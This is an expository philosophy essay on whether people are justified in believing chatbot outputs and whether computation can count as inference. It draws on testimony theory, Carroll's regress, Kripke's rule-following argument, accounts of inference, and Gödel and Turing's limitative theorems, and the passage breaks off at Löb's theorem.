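# Can Computation Reason, and Can Its Outputs Be Trusted? Machine Outputs as Grounds for Belief

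## Believing something because a machine says so

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes a belief reasonable. For most of its history it dealt with beliefs that people get from their senses, their own thinking or one another. Machines now supply many beliefs too. Thermometers and calculators have long done so in a small way. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, people have also formed beliefs by reading sentences that a computer composed in reply to their questions. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) asks whether people are justified in forming beliefs this way and, if so, where the justification comes from. Two further questions bear on the answer: whether a process inside a computer can be reasoning at all, and whether a person can trust its output or only rely on it.

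A user asks a chatbot whether 2,047 and 8,191 are prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and themselves. The chatbot replies that 2,047 is not prime, because it equals 23 × 89, and that 8,191 is prime. Both statements are true, but only the first comes with the means to check it. Once the user has multiplied 23 by 89 and got 2,047, it no longer matters where the factors came from.

A user who is told that 8,191 is prime can't confirm it with a single arithmetic step. The user has to show that no whole number between 1 and 8,191 divides it, and the schoolbook way is trial division. If 8,191 were the product of two smaller numbers, at least one of them would be 90 or less, since 91 × 91 is already 8,281. Some prime below 90 would then divide 8,191. There are 24 such primes, from 2 to 89, and dividing by each leaves a remainder, so 8,191 is prime. Most people will rely on the machine's reply instead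 of doing these divisions.

Someone who knows more number theory has less to check. The number 8,191 is 2¹³ − 1, and it has long been known that any prime factor of 2ᵖ − 1, where p is an odd prime, leaves remainder 1 on division by 2p. Here 2p is 26, so only 53 and 79 remain of the 24 candidates. Neither divides 8,191 (the remainders are 29 and 54), so it is prime. But a user who has read this theorem and never proved it is relying on number theorists instead of the chatbot.

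### Four grounds for the same belief

A ground for a belief is something that makes it reasonable to hold, such as a proof, an observation or someone's word. The belief that 8,191 is prime can have at least four grounds.

The user can work it out, as above. The user's ground for believing the result is then the calculation, which the user has in full. The user may make mistakes, but rechecking the divisions will usually reveal them.

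Alternatively, the user can read the machine as an instrument. Suppose a desk calculator has a green lamp that lights up whenever the number on the display is prime. The lamp shows that a number is prime as the height of the mercury in a thermometer shows the temperature, without anyone telling the user anything. The user's belief is reasonable because of the connection between the lamp and primality, which the user can test on numbers already known to be prime or not.

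A person can also tell the user that something is so, offering their word as a reason to believe it. Philosophers call this testimony. The speaker stands behind the statement and is open to blame if it was careless. Testimony can still be wrong. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents p for which, he stated, 2ᵖ − 1 is prime. The list correctly included 13, which gives 8,191, and left out 11, which gives 2,047. But it wrongly included 67 and 257, which give numbers too large for Mersenne or any of his contemporaries to have tested. It took about three centuries to correct the whole list.

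None of these descriptions quite fits the chatbot's reply. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, gives the example of a driver who believes a road is closed because the car's navigation system announces it. Like an instrument, the system is not a person, but it gives the driver a sentence, as testimony does, rather than a dial or lamp to interpret. Freiman calls the driver's belief technology-based, to distinguish it from beliefs based on instruments or testimony.

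Most philosophers who have written on the subject do not count a machine's output as testimony, and Freiman finds three assumptions behind this view. A testifier must intend to convey the information, must be answerable for it as a rational and responsible agent, and must be the sort of thing that one can trust. On the usual view a machine meets none of these conditions, so when its output is false, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. But an output can be a ground for belief without being testimony. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman discusses, calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", yet she grants that a traveller who finds out that a machine produced them need not lose her basis for believing them. It is harder to say what sort of ground an output provides and how anyone should weigh it. Magnus (2024), in *On trusting chatbots*,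 goes through the strategies that people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty.

### Reliance and dependence

Anyone who believes the lamp, the friar or the chatbot is relying on it. To rely on a person or thing is to act or believe on the expectation that it will perform as needed. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard 2026) gives the example of a skydiver relying on a parachute. People can rely on one another in much the same way. Pritchard describes a slapdash tax advisor whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits has good reason to rely on the advisor without trusting him. Trusting a person therefore takes more than reliance, though philosophers disagree about what else it takes. Someone let down by a person they trusted has been betrayed, whereas a skydiver whose parachute fails to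 open has only had an expectation disappointed.

People sometimes rely on a machine for convenience. A user who accepts that 8,191 is prime could do the divisions but prefers not to. No one could test 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1 by hand in a lifetime, because it has more than 41 million digits. Mathematicians announced it as a prime in October 2024, and anyone who believes that it is prime is epistemically dependent, which means that the grounds for their belief lie with someone or something else and they cannot check it alone.

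Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that educated people normally hold many beliefs on the word of others. Each of us believes too much to have gathered all the evidence, much of which is open only to those with long training, and "intellect is too small and life too short". Such beliefs can still be rational, Hardwig argued, because a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable opinions than one who deferred to people who know more. But Hardwig was writing about human experts, and somebody normally has the evidence for what a human expert says. With a chatbot, there may be nobody, even among its engineers, who can follow the steps that led to its answer, a condition philosophers call opacity.

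Many people now get information from AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026, in which 42% said they use chatbots to search for information and 20% said they use them to get medical advice. About a quarter use a chatbot every day, and six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. These figures don't measure belief directly, since people can read a summary and discount it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults taken in March 2026, 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year before, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. These two results need not conflict, although a computer scientist at the university called them a contradiction. The pollsters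 asked how often people can trust the information, which is close to asking how often it is accurate, and it makes sense to use a source that is only sometimes accurate if one checks it.

It is less clear how many people check machine outputs. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that across 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents get news from chatbots and 4% always or often click through to the original source. These self-reports suggest that about half of chatbot news users do not usually open the source.

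### Computation, inference and the language model

Computation transforms symbols or numbers by steps determined by their form, not their meaning. For example, a child can use long division to divide 8,191 by 7 and get 1,170 with remainder 1 without knowing what a prime is or why the result might matter. Inference, the core case of reasoning, is coming to believe a conclusion on the basis of premises.

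A person who uses trial division to show that 8,191 is prime both computes and infers. The 24 divisions are computation. The last step is an inference: no prime below 90 divides 8,191; if 8,191 were not prime, one of them would; therefore it is prime. Now suppose a ten-line program performs the same divisions and prints "prime" because every remainder was nonzero. It has done all the arithmetic, but the printout would look the same whether or not it had inferred anything. Asking whether it has is about the simplest way to ask whether computation can be reasoning.

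A chatbot's reply may not come from any such program. The chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network (a very large web of simple numerical operations) trained to predict the next piece of text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how it works. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts these lists, layer by layer, based on the other tokens around it. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the earlier ones, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The system adds a probable token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until the reply is complete. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text and code, often trillions of words, and becomes good at continuing a text but poor at following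 instructions. Posttraining then adapts it for conversation, using sample exchanges and responses that people have ranked.

The most advanced models get further training in writing a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before the answer. For 8,191, it might work through the divisions one at a time. The network takes in everything written so far each time it produces a new token, so it can use earlier steps in later ones and solve some many-step problems that it could not solve in a single pass. Millière and Buckner caution against reading the chain of thought as a transcript of reasoning, citing experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right.

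*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. In fact 9,677 is prime, and the last digits show that the multiplication is wrong, since 3 × 5 ends in a 5. Yet when the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. They suggest that the model first produced the wrong answer and then a factorisation consistent with it. If so, the explanation gave the reader a reason that had played no part in producing the answer.

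A second case points to a different cause. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) examines the false factorisation 10,463 = 103 × 101 (the true product is 10,403) and links it to the tokens "104", "63" and "prime" in the prompt. The model gave the same factorisation when the prompt was a nonsensical sentence containing the number and the word "prime", so the error looks much more like an association between pieces of text than a mistake in division. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that cleaner training data would not remove errors altogether, because the objectives of training would lead to some even if every example were true.

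These are failures of particular models, and sums of this size are no longer a fair test of the best ones. Beisbart notes that in 2025 a version of Google's model Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But readers of a better model's output are still in the same position. "10,463 = 103 × 101" and "2,047 = 23 × 89" have the same form and sound equally confident, so readers have to multiply to find out which is right. If the model says only "8,191 is prime", they have no multiplication to check.

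### Why there are two questions

Whether a machine reasons and whether to trust it are different questions, though they are easy to confuse. It is not safe to believe an answer just because the chain of thought is impressive, or to dismiss it just because one regards a language model as mere statistics.

Whether language models reason does not settle whether people should believe what chatbots tell them. Hardly anyone thinks that a pocket calculator reasons, yet accountants are right to rely on one. Swindlers do reason, often very well, and this makes them more dangerous. Honest reasoners can also be wrong. Mersenne could think as clearly as anyone in 1644, but readers who accepted his claim that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime ended up with a false belief.

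Some arguments connect the questions, but they need extra premises. Pritchard holds that an informant deserves the kind of trust we place in people only if it presents information that it believes to be true. On Pritchard's view, generative AI only mimics thought and does not understand its own outputs, so it believes nothing and cannot qualify. A critic can deny that trust in an informant requires the informant to have beliefs, or deny that language models lack them. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only interpersonal trust and gives no reason to stop relying on calculators. To show that people should not rely on generative AI either, Pritchard needs a separate argument about how easily an accurate output could have been false.

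## From 1895: whether following a rule is drawing a conclusion

The ten-line program that prints "prime" follows a rule: if every remainder is nonzero, print the word. A person who looks at the same remainders and concludes that 8,191 is prime also seems to follow a rule, one of logic. If drawing a conclusion is only following a rule, the program does it as well as the person. In 1895, the Oxford mathematician Charles Dodgson, writing as Lewis Carroll, raised a serious difficulty for this idea in a short dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in their introduction to it that the dialogue drew no reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

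### Carroll's regress

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise has Achilles write down a small piece of Euclid's geometry, two premises and a conclusion:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that Z follows from them, and it challenges Achilles to force it logically to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees once Achilles has written C in his notebook. But someone could accept all three premises without seeing that they lead to Z, so Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D and asks for E, which covers A to D in the same way. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the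 Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to come.

Every statement that Achilles adds is true. But A and B already entail Z, since they can't both be true while Z is false, so adding C and D doesn't make the argument stronger. The Tortoise has all the premises it needs but has not inferred Z from them, and Achilles keeps offering it more premises.

Logicians therefore distinguish premises from rules of inference. A premise is a statement that one can accept or reject. Modus ponens is a rule that lets one conclude Q from P and "if P, then Q". One can accept a statement describing this rule and still not conclude Q. A formal system with axioms but no rules of inference proves nothing beyond its axioms. Similarly, a programmer can store P and "if P, then Q" in a file, and even add a line stating that Q follows, but nothing happens until some part of the machine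 acts on the file. Eventually, a mechanism has to produce Q without looking up a further instruction.

### Plus or quus?

If a person or a machine has a rule by acting in a certain way, and not by accepting a statement, it should be possible to say which rule it is. Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) argues that this is much harder than it looks. Kripke drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* points out, offered it only as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".

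Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives the example. Someone who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57 now meets "68 + 57" and answers 125. A sceptic asks how this person can be sure of having meant plus by "+" in the past, and not quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes quus as ⊕ and defines it like this:

- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
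- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

All the person's earlier sums fit both functions. If "+" meant quus, the answer to "68 + 57" that is consistent with past usage is 5. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and asks only what fact about the person makes it true that "+" meant plus.

Past instructions don't settle it, because they covered a finite number of examples and 68 + 57 was not among them. A lecture outline, *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*, lists further answers that Kripke rejects. One is that the person learned a procedure, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic can then ask whether "count" meant counting, or something that differs from counting once a heap reaches 57. Another is that the person meant plus because they are disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that a disposition does not justify an answer. People who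 are disposed to forget to carry the one are making mistakes, not correctly computing some other function.

Kripke argued that a machine does no better, even though anyone can open it up and see how it works, because it is finite and can break. He developed the point in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the argument from a transcript, using multiplication as the example.

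Real machines have limited memory. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can still add numbers of any length if it receives their digits from right to left, because it only has to remember whether to carry a one. But no such machine can multiply correctly at every length. Suppose it has to multiply a 1 followed by n zeros by itself, which gives a 1 followed by 2n zeros. After reading the leading 1 of each factor, it receives no more digits but must still write n − 1 zeros and then a 1. If n is larger than the number of its states, it enters some state twice while writing these zeros. From then on it repeats the same steps and never writes the 1.

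One can say instead that the machine is running a program for an ideal computer with unlimited memory. But every physical device that runs such a program makes occasional errors and eventually breaks down. What it does before then fits both multiplication and what Burgess calls nultiplication, which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero for the rest.

The obvious reply is that the device would always give the product if it never malfunctioned. Kripke's answer, which Burgess regards as the crucial point, is that to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics does not determine what a thing is supposed to do. A device that gives zero above N counts as a faulty multiplier or a perfect nultiplier, depending on what it is supposed to compute. If people built it, their intentions decide this. No known intentions decide it for a brain, or for a machine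 that fell from the sky.

Kripke's argument also applies to logic. A machine that has always produced Q from P and "if P, then Q" may be applying modus ponens or a rule that agrees with it only for sentences of fewer than a trillion letters. Stabler replied in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the usual explanation of how a physical device can compute a function avoids Kripke's objection without being circular. Even if Kripke is right, engineers can still say that a calculator adds, because they know what its makers intended. A language model is a harder case because training produces most of its procedures without anyone specifying them.

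### Boghossian's taking condition

Carroll and Kripke raise problems for simple accounts of inference but don't say what inference is. The philosopher Paul Boghossian tries to say what it is in *What is inference?* (2012), starting from an everyday case. On waking, he recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet, and this affects which shoes he puts on. The thought is quick and takes hardly any effort, but he regards it as a conscious and voluntary act.

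Drawing a conclusion must involve more than having some beliefs cause another. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but he is not treating his fun as evidence of suffering. Causation is still not enough when the premises happen to entail the conclusion. The blog post *Inference and Experience* points out that a mind might "just blankly move" from P and "if P, then Q" to Q.

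Boghossian's answer is the taking condition, under which someone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of this. In the rain case, the reasoner sees last night's rain as a reason to think that the streets are wet, while the gloomy man sees no such connection. The condition would also explain why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The proof is very long, so nobody can see in one step that the theorem follows.

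In the later paper Boghossian adds that we are responsible for our inferences. Digestion can also go well or badly, but we don't blame people for digesting badly, because they don't control it. He rules out "machine inferences" because, if a machine reasons badly, we blame at most its designers, builders or users. This argument is limited, since he says he is stipulating which kind of inference interests him. A critic who wants to know whether machines infer in some other sense can accept everything he says about blame.

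Carroll's regress returns when one asks what the taking does. Suppose it is a belief that the two premises about rain support the conclusion about the streets. If this belief works as a third premise, the thinker is inferring from three premises, and the condition requires him to take those three to support the conclusion. That further belief becomes a fourth premise, and so on without end.

Calling the taking a rule instead of a premise may not stop the regress. Wright (2013) poses a dilemma in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*. Suppose the taking is general, for example that all steps of the modus ponens form are in order. To apply it, the thinker has to reason that this step has that form and is therefore in order, which is another inference. Suppose instead that the taking concerns only the step at hand. People can make an unlimited number of different inferences, so they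 would have to derive each particular taking from something general, which also requires an inference. Wright adds that making the process unconscious doesn't help, since the unconscious parts of the mind can't complete infinitely many steps either.

Boghossian once thought that these problems had no solution but now offers one. On his view, it simply strikes us that Q must be true if P and "if P, then Q" are, and we don't infer basic takings like this one. He also says that a general state of mind can guide what we do without further inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right doesn't have to reason from this intention at every stroke.

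The tennis example is convincing, but it may prove too much. Wright had already argued that if a state can guide a thinker in this way, some rational transitions don't need a taking. It is then hard to see why inference couldn't be one of them.

In a footnote, Wright also raises a case much like a chatbot user's. Suppose I accept some premises, am told that they support a conclusion, and accept the conclusion for that reason. I take the premises to support it, and I believe it because of this, but I haven't carried out the inference myself. So even if the taking condition is necessary for inference, it doesn't look sufficient.

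### Doing without the condition

Wright would replace the condition with what he calls the Simple Proposal. On this proposal, a thinker infers q from some premises when he accepts each premise, moves to accept q, and does so for the reason that he accepts the premises. Wright compares this with ordinary action. If someone heads for the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge, that desire and belief are her reasons for going, and she needn't also think they are good reasons. A child or a smart dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

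We act on our desires and beliefs without consulting a rule that says to. Someone who hardly ever acted on her supposed desires and beliefs would give us no grounds for saying she had them. Wright thinks the basic rules of logic are related to belief in the same way. On his view, to believe P and "if P, then Q" is partly to be someone who moves on to Q.

This stops the regress but does not easily account for bad reasoning. Some people regularly go from "if P, then Q" and "not P" to "not Q", a fallacy known as denying the antecedent. They are inferring, though badly, and nobody has to reason like this to have beliefs. Wright admits the difficulty. He also has no analysis of what it is to believe something for a reason, which we would need to apply his proposal to a machine.

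McHugh and Way (2016) raise other objections in *Against the Taking Condition*. Children seem to reason before they have any concept of one thing supporting another. A taking may also itself be inferred. A detective who takes it that the fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it has probably inferred this from what fingerprints generally show.

They also doubt that the gloomy man is good evidence for the condition. Everyone needs an account of the right kind of causal connection, because a taking could itself cause a belief by a fluke. That account would probably rule out the gloomy man without mentioning takings. They suggest that whatever explains why nobody can see in one step that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms might also explain directly why nobody can make the inference.

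McHugh and Way keep the weaker claim that inferring commits you to the premises' supporting the conclusion. It would be irrational, for example, to infer from your horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that the horoscope doesn't support this. But you can be committed to something you have never thought about, as people are to many consequences of their beliefs. This seems a strong case against the taking condition as a requirement on all inference. It leaves open what separates an inference from a mere chain of thoughts, a question McHugh and Way say they are not trying to answer.

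### Unaware reasoners and takings in the act

Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people can infer without being able to tell what they are responding to and why. In one example, you are in line at the post office, listening to the clerk, and it strikes you that she is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the packages, but you couldn't say that these are what you are responding to. In another, you go off pepperoni pizza after one slice, knowing only that it seems yucky. You are responding to the salt and grease, to its reminding you of someone you dislike, and to moral arguments against eating meat that have begun to move you.

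Siegel counts both as inferences because the conclusions are better or worse founded depending on what they rest on. Your enemy's liking for pepperoni, for instance, is a poor reason to think badly of it. A defender of takings could say that you take these things to support your conclusion but can't become aware that you do. But Siegel finds it hard to say what such a hidden taking would add to your responding to them.

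On this view, inferring is a distinctive way of reaching a conclusion in response to information. Siegel explains it mostly through contrasts. Someone who searches three rooms for a passport and then comes to believe that it is nowhere in the house may be responding to the search, or the belief may just have popped up. Someone who sees that the sky is dark and then remembers to buy lightbulbs may only be associating dark with light. These contrasts are useful, but Siegel does not claim to analyze inference, and without an analysis it isn't clear how to tell which kind of response a machine is making.

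In *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*, Blake-Turner (2020) holds that only the premises cause the conclusion, and that the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion in the act of drawing it. On the usual view, this taking comes first and helps to cause the conclusion, so one has to explain where it came from and what it does. Blake-Turner compares inferring with promising. A nod can commit you to delivering a message, though you never think "I hereby commit to delivering the message". Similarly, making an inference commits you to the premises supporting the conclusion. Since the taking neither precedes the inference nor serves as one of its premises, the regress can't start.

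But not every transition from some beliefs to another is an inference. Blake-Turner says that a transition is an inference when it commits the thinker in this way, and doubts that anyone needs to give independent conditions for when it does. That may be adequate for people, who we already know make commitments, but it helps much less with something whose ability to commit itself is in dispute.

Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes that a thinker takes premises to support a conclusion through an epistemic feeling, which is something between a bare causal chain and a belief about that support.

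### Rules in the architecture

The account most favourable to machines comes from philosophers who were mainly interested in human psychology. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, use Carroll's regress to argue that a mind can't represent all the rules it uses. Some must belong to its architecture, meaning that whenever the system forms a representation that fits the first part of the rule it will, other things being equal, form one that fits the second part. They call the simplest inferences "bare inferential transitions". A transition from state A to state B is one of these if:

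- A and B are made of parts arranged as in a sentence, not as in a picture;
- the architecture contains a rule whose two parts A and B fit because of how their own parts are arranged;
- no other factor is responsible for the transition.

The gloomy man's thoughts fail this test because an association, not a logical rule, links them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add a way to tell inference from association. If you learn that bananas are really red and that an elaborate prank had fooled you, you will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. Good reasons don't break an association, which weakens only when you repeatedly meet one thing without the other.

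They also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012), who showed people a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for 2.5 seconds and then p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made q easier to process. Flashing q instead did not make p easier to process, although the first sentence had mentioned both. So people seem to apply modus ponens automatically, rather than merely associating p with q. The experiment doesn't by itself show that they inferred q, since a sentence can become easier to process without the person coming to believe it.

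Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that having a rule in one's architecture is already an implicit kind of taking. They describe a logician who rejects modus ponens in theory but whose mind still applies it. She makes the inference without endorsing it. She lacks explicit taking, which they define as being disposed to think "P, therefore Q".

They set Kripke's sceptic aside, saying that cognitive science needs an account of these transitions even if it is sometimes indeterminate which rule a mind contains. On their account, an error occurs when something from outside the system, or from a lower level such as a blow to the head, interrupts its normal functioning. But the sceptic was asking what normal functioning is. If a device runs out of memory at N, it has broken down if it is a multiplier but is working normally if it is a nultiplier, so we can't tell whether there has been an error unless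 we already know which it is.

The account also implies, surprisingly, that the ten-line program does not infer that 8,191 is prime. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mention a system with a routine for going straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". The system follows a rule, but the rule is about rain and streets, so it isn't a logical one. In the same way, the program goes from nonzero remainders to "prime" by a rule about primes. A program would come closer to inferring if it stored "no prime below 90 divides 8,191" and "if no prime below 90 divides 8,191, then 8,191 is prime", and produced "8,191 is prime" by a rule that works for any two sentences of this form.

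### A machine that applies modus ponens correctly

Suppose a machine does this with every pair of sentences it receives and never makes a mistake. Only the first verdict below comes directly from its author, and the others follow from what each account requires.

| Account | Does the machine infer Q? |
|---|---|
| Boghossian | No. It does not control its reasoning in the way that would make it responsible for it. |
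| Wright | Only if it accepts both premises and they are its reasons for accepting Q. It needs no view about whether they support Q. |
| McHugh and Way | The lack of a taking does not rule it out. But inferring is something an agent does, and it commits the agent to the premises' supporting Q. |
| Siegel | Only if Q is the right kind of response to its information, so that Q is well or badly founded. It needn't know what it is responding to. |
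| Blake-Turner | Only if producing Q commits it to the premises' supporting Q and so opens it to rational criticism. |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Yes, if its sentences are thoughts and modus ponens is part of its architecture. |

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account applies to a computer only if its symbols have meaning, because the account describes transitions between mental representations, which have meaning as well as form. John Searle argued in 1980, using his Chinese Room thought experiment, that a program cannot give symbols meaning.

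The designers could make the machine print "P; if P, then Q; therefore Q" each time. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would count this as explicit taking if the printout expressed a thought that the machine was disposed to have. Otherwise, "therefore" would be just another printed word, and the machine would be no closer to inferring Q than when it printed Q alone.

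## From 1931: what theorems about computation imply for trusting a machine

A machine that starts from true premises and applies modus ponens without error never prints a falsehood. Whether or not it infers anything, its user seems to have excellent grounds for believing what it prints. But a machine can avoid falsehoods by printing very little, so the user also needs to know how many truths it can print. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such a machine always leaves out some truths. Later theorems connect what a machine must leave out with what people assume about it.

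### Gödel's unprovable sentence

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are exact enough for a machine to check whether any list of sentences is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if, for every sentence, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, is that no consistent formal system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic is complete.

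The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out the proof. Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as zeros and ones. Facts about what a system F can prove then become facts about numbers, which F can express. Write Prov(A) for the arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when F has a proof of A. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which F proves:

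G if and only if not Prov(G)

So G is true exactly when F has no proof of it. Suppose F did prove G. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that F can carry out in arithmetic, so F would also prove Prov(G). From the equivalence it would then prove "not G", and so be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, which means G is true. F doesn't prove "not G" either, provided it never wrongly proves that a number with some checkable property exists.

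A stronger system can still prove G. If we add G to F as an axiom, the enlarged system proves G in one line, but it has a Gödel sentence of its own.

Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, follows from the same reasoning. The argument that a consistent F has no proof of G is elementary enough to formalize in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent F does. An inconsistent system also proves its own consistency, because it proves every sentence.

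### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops. A program that tests whether a number is prime by trial division always halts, because it has only finitely many divisors to try. Another program might search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stop when it finds some. It never halts, but nobody could prove this before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. A general method for predicting whether programs halt would have settled the question mechanically.

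The English mathematician Alan Turing showed in a 1936–7 paper that no such method exists. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. Then a program D could take the text of any program P and use H to check whether P halts when given its own text as input. D is written to loop forever if H outputs "halts" and to stop if H outputs "doesn't halt". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H's answer is wrong and H can't exist.

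In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing, Turing considered what such results imply about intelligence. He imagined an opponent who points out that a machine for sorting provable formulas from unprovable ones must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and eventually decide. Turing thought this unfair to the machine. One could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not presented as infallible.

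The halting theorem rules out a program that answers every question and is always right. It allows a program that avoids errors by sometimes declining to answer. A program that always prints "don't know" is never wrong, but it is useless. Turing's remark leaves open how many questions an infallible machine must leave unanswered.

### Lucas and Penrose on minds and machines

Some philosophers have taken Gödel's theorem to show that people can do something no machine can. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used it against mechanism, the view that the mind is a kind of machine. His argument runs as follows:

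1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and starting assumptions. One can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, and the machine can produce as true only what that system proves.
2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
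4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot. As this holds for any machine, no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Adding the sentence to the machine doesn't help the mechanist, since that makes a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a routine for adding Gödel sentences endlessly has another that it can't produce. Turing had already replied to this kind of argument in 1950, calling a win over a single machine a "petty triumph" because nobody can beat all machines at once. Lucas answers that he doesn't need to, because the mechanist has to name one machine that does everything a mind can do, and he can find a gap in whichever one is named.

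The main objection concerns step 3. Gödel's proof shows that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is a model of her own mind, she has to know that she herself is consistent. But if she really is a consistent machine of this kind, then by Gödel's second theorem she can't prove it. Lucas discusses this objection and attributes it to the logician Hartley Rogers. He also reports a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that people are inconsistent machines, in which case the argument doesn't apply to them.

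Lucas replies that an inconsistent system proves everything, while people are selective about what they accept. He regards their contradictions as mistakes and says they withdraw one of the two claims once they notice. He concludes that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds. But finding and removing some contradictions doesn't show that no others remain. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was part of common-sense thinking about collections until it turned out to be inconsistent.

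The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* surveys many other replies. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that people may be machines too complicated for anyone to write down the corresponding formal system, so nobody could construct its Gödel sentence. Gödel was more cautious than Lucas, concluding in a 1951 lecture only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable.

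The physicist Roger Penrose gave a new version of the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore tell that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, even though it now captures everything I can work out. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

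David Chalmers thinks the weakest point in Penrose's argument is the claim that I know I am sound, and argues that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. If he is right, Penrose has given people a reason to stop claiming to know that they are sound, whether or not they are machines. Drew McDermott raises the case of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) in 1879. Mathematicians accepted the proof until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only the results they regard as "unassailably" true have to be sound. But he does not explain precisely how to tell which results these are.

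### Löb's theorem

A person who wants to know whether to believe what a formal system proves might hope that the system itself can help. Consistency is not enough for this purpose, since a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. The person wants the system to be sound. No single sentence of F can express that everything F proves is true, because F can't define truth for its own language. But for each sentence A, F can express:

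if Prov(A), then A

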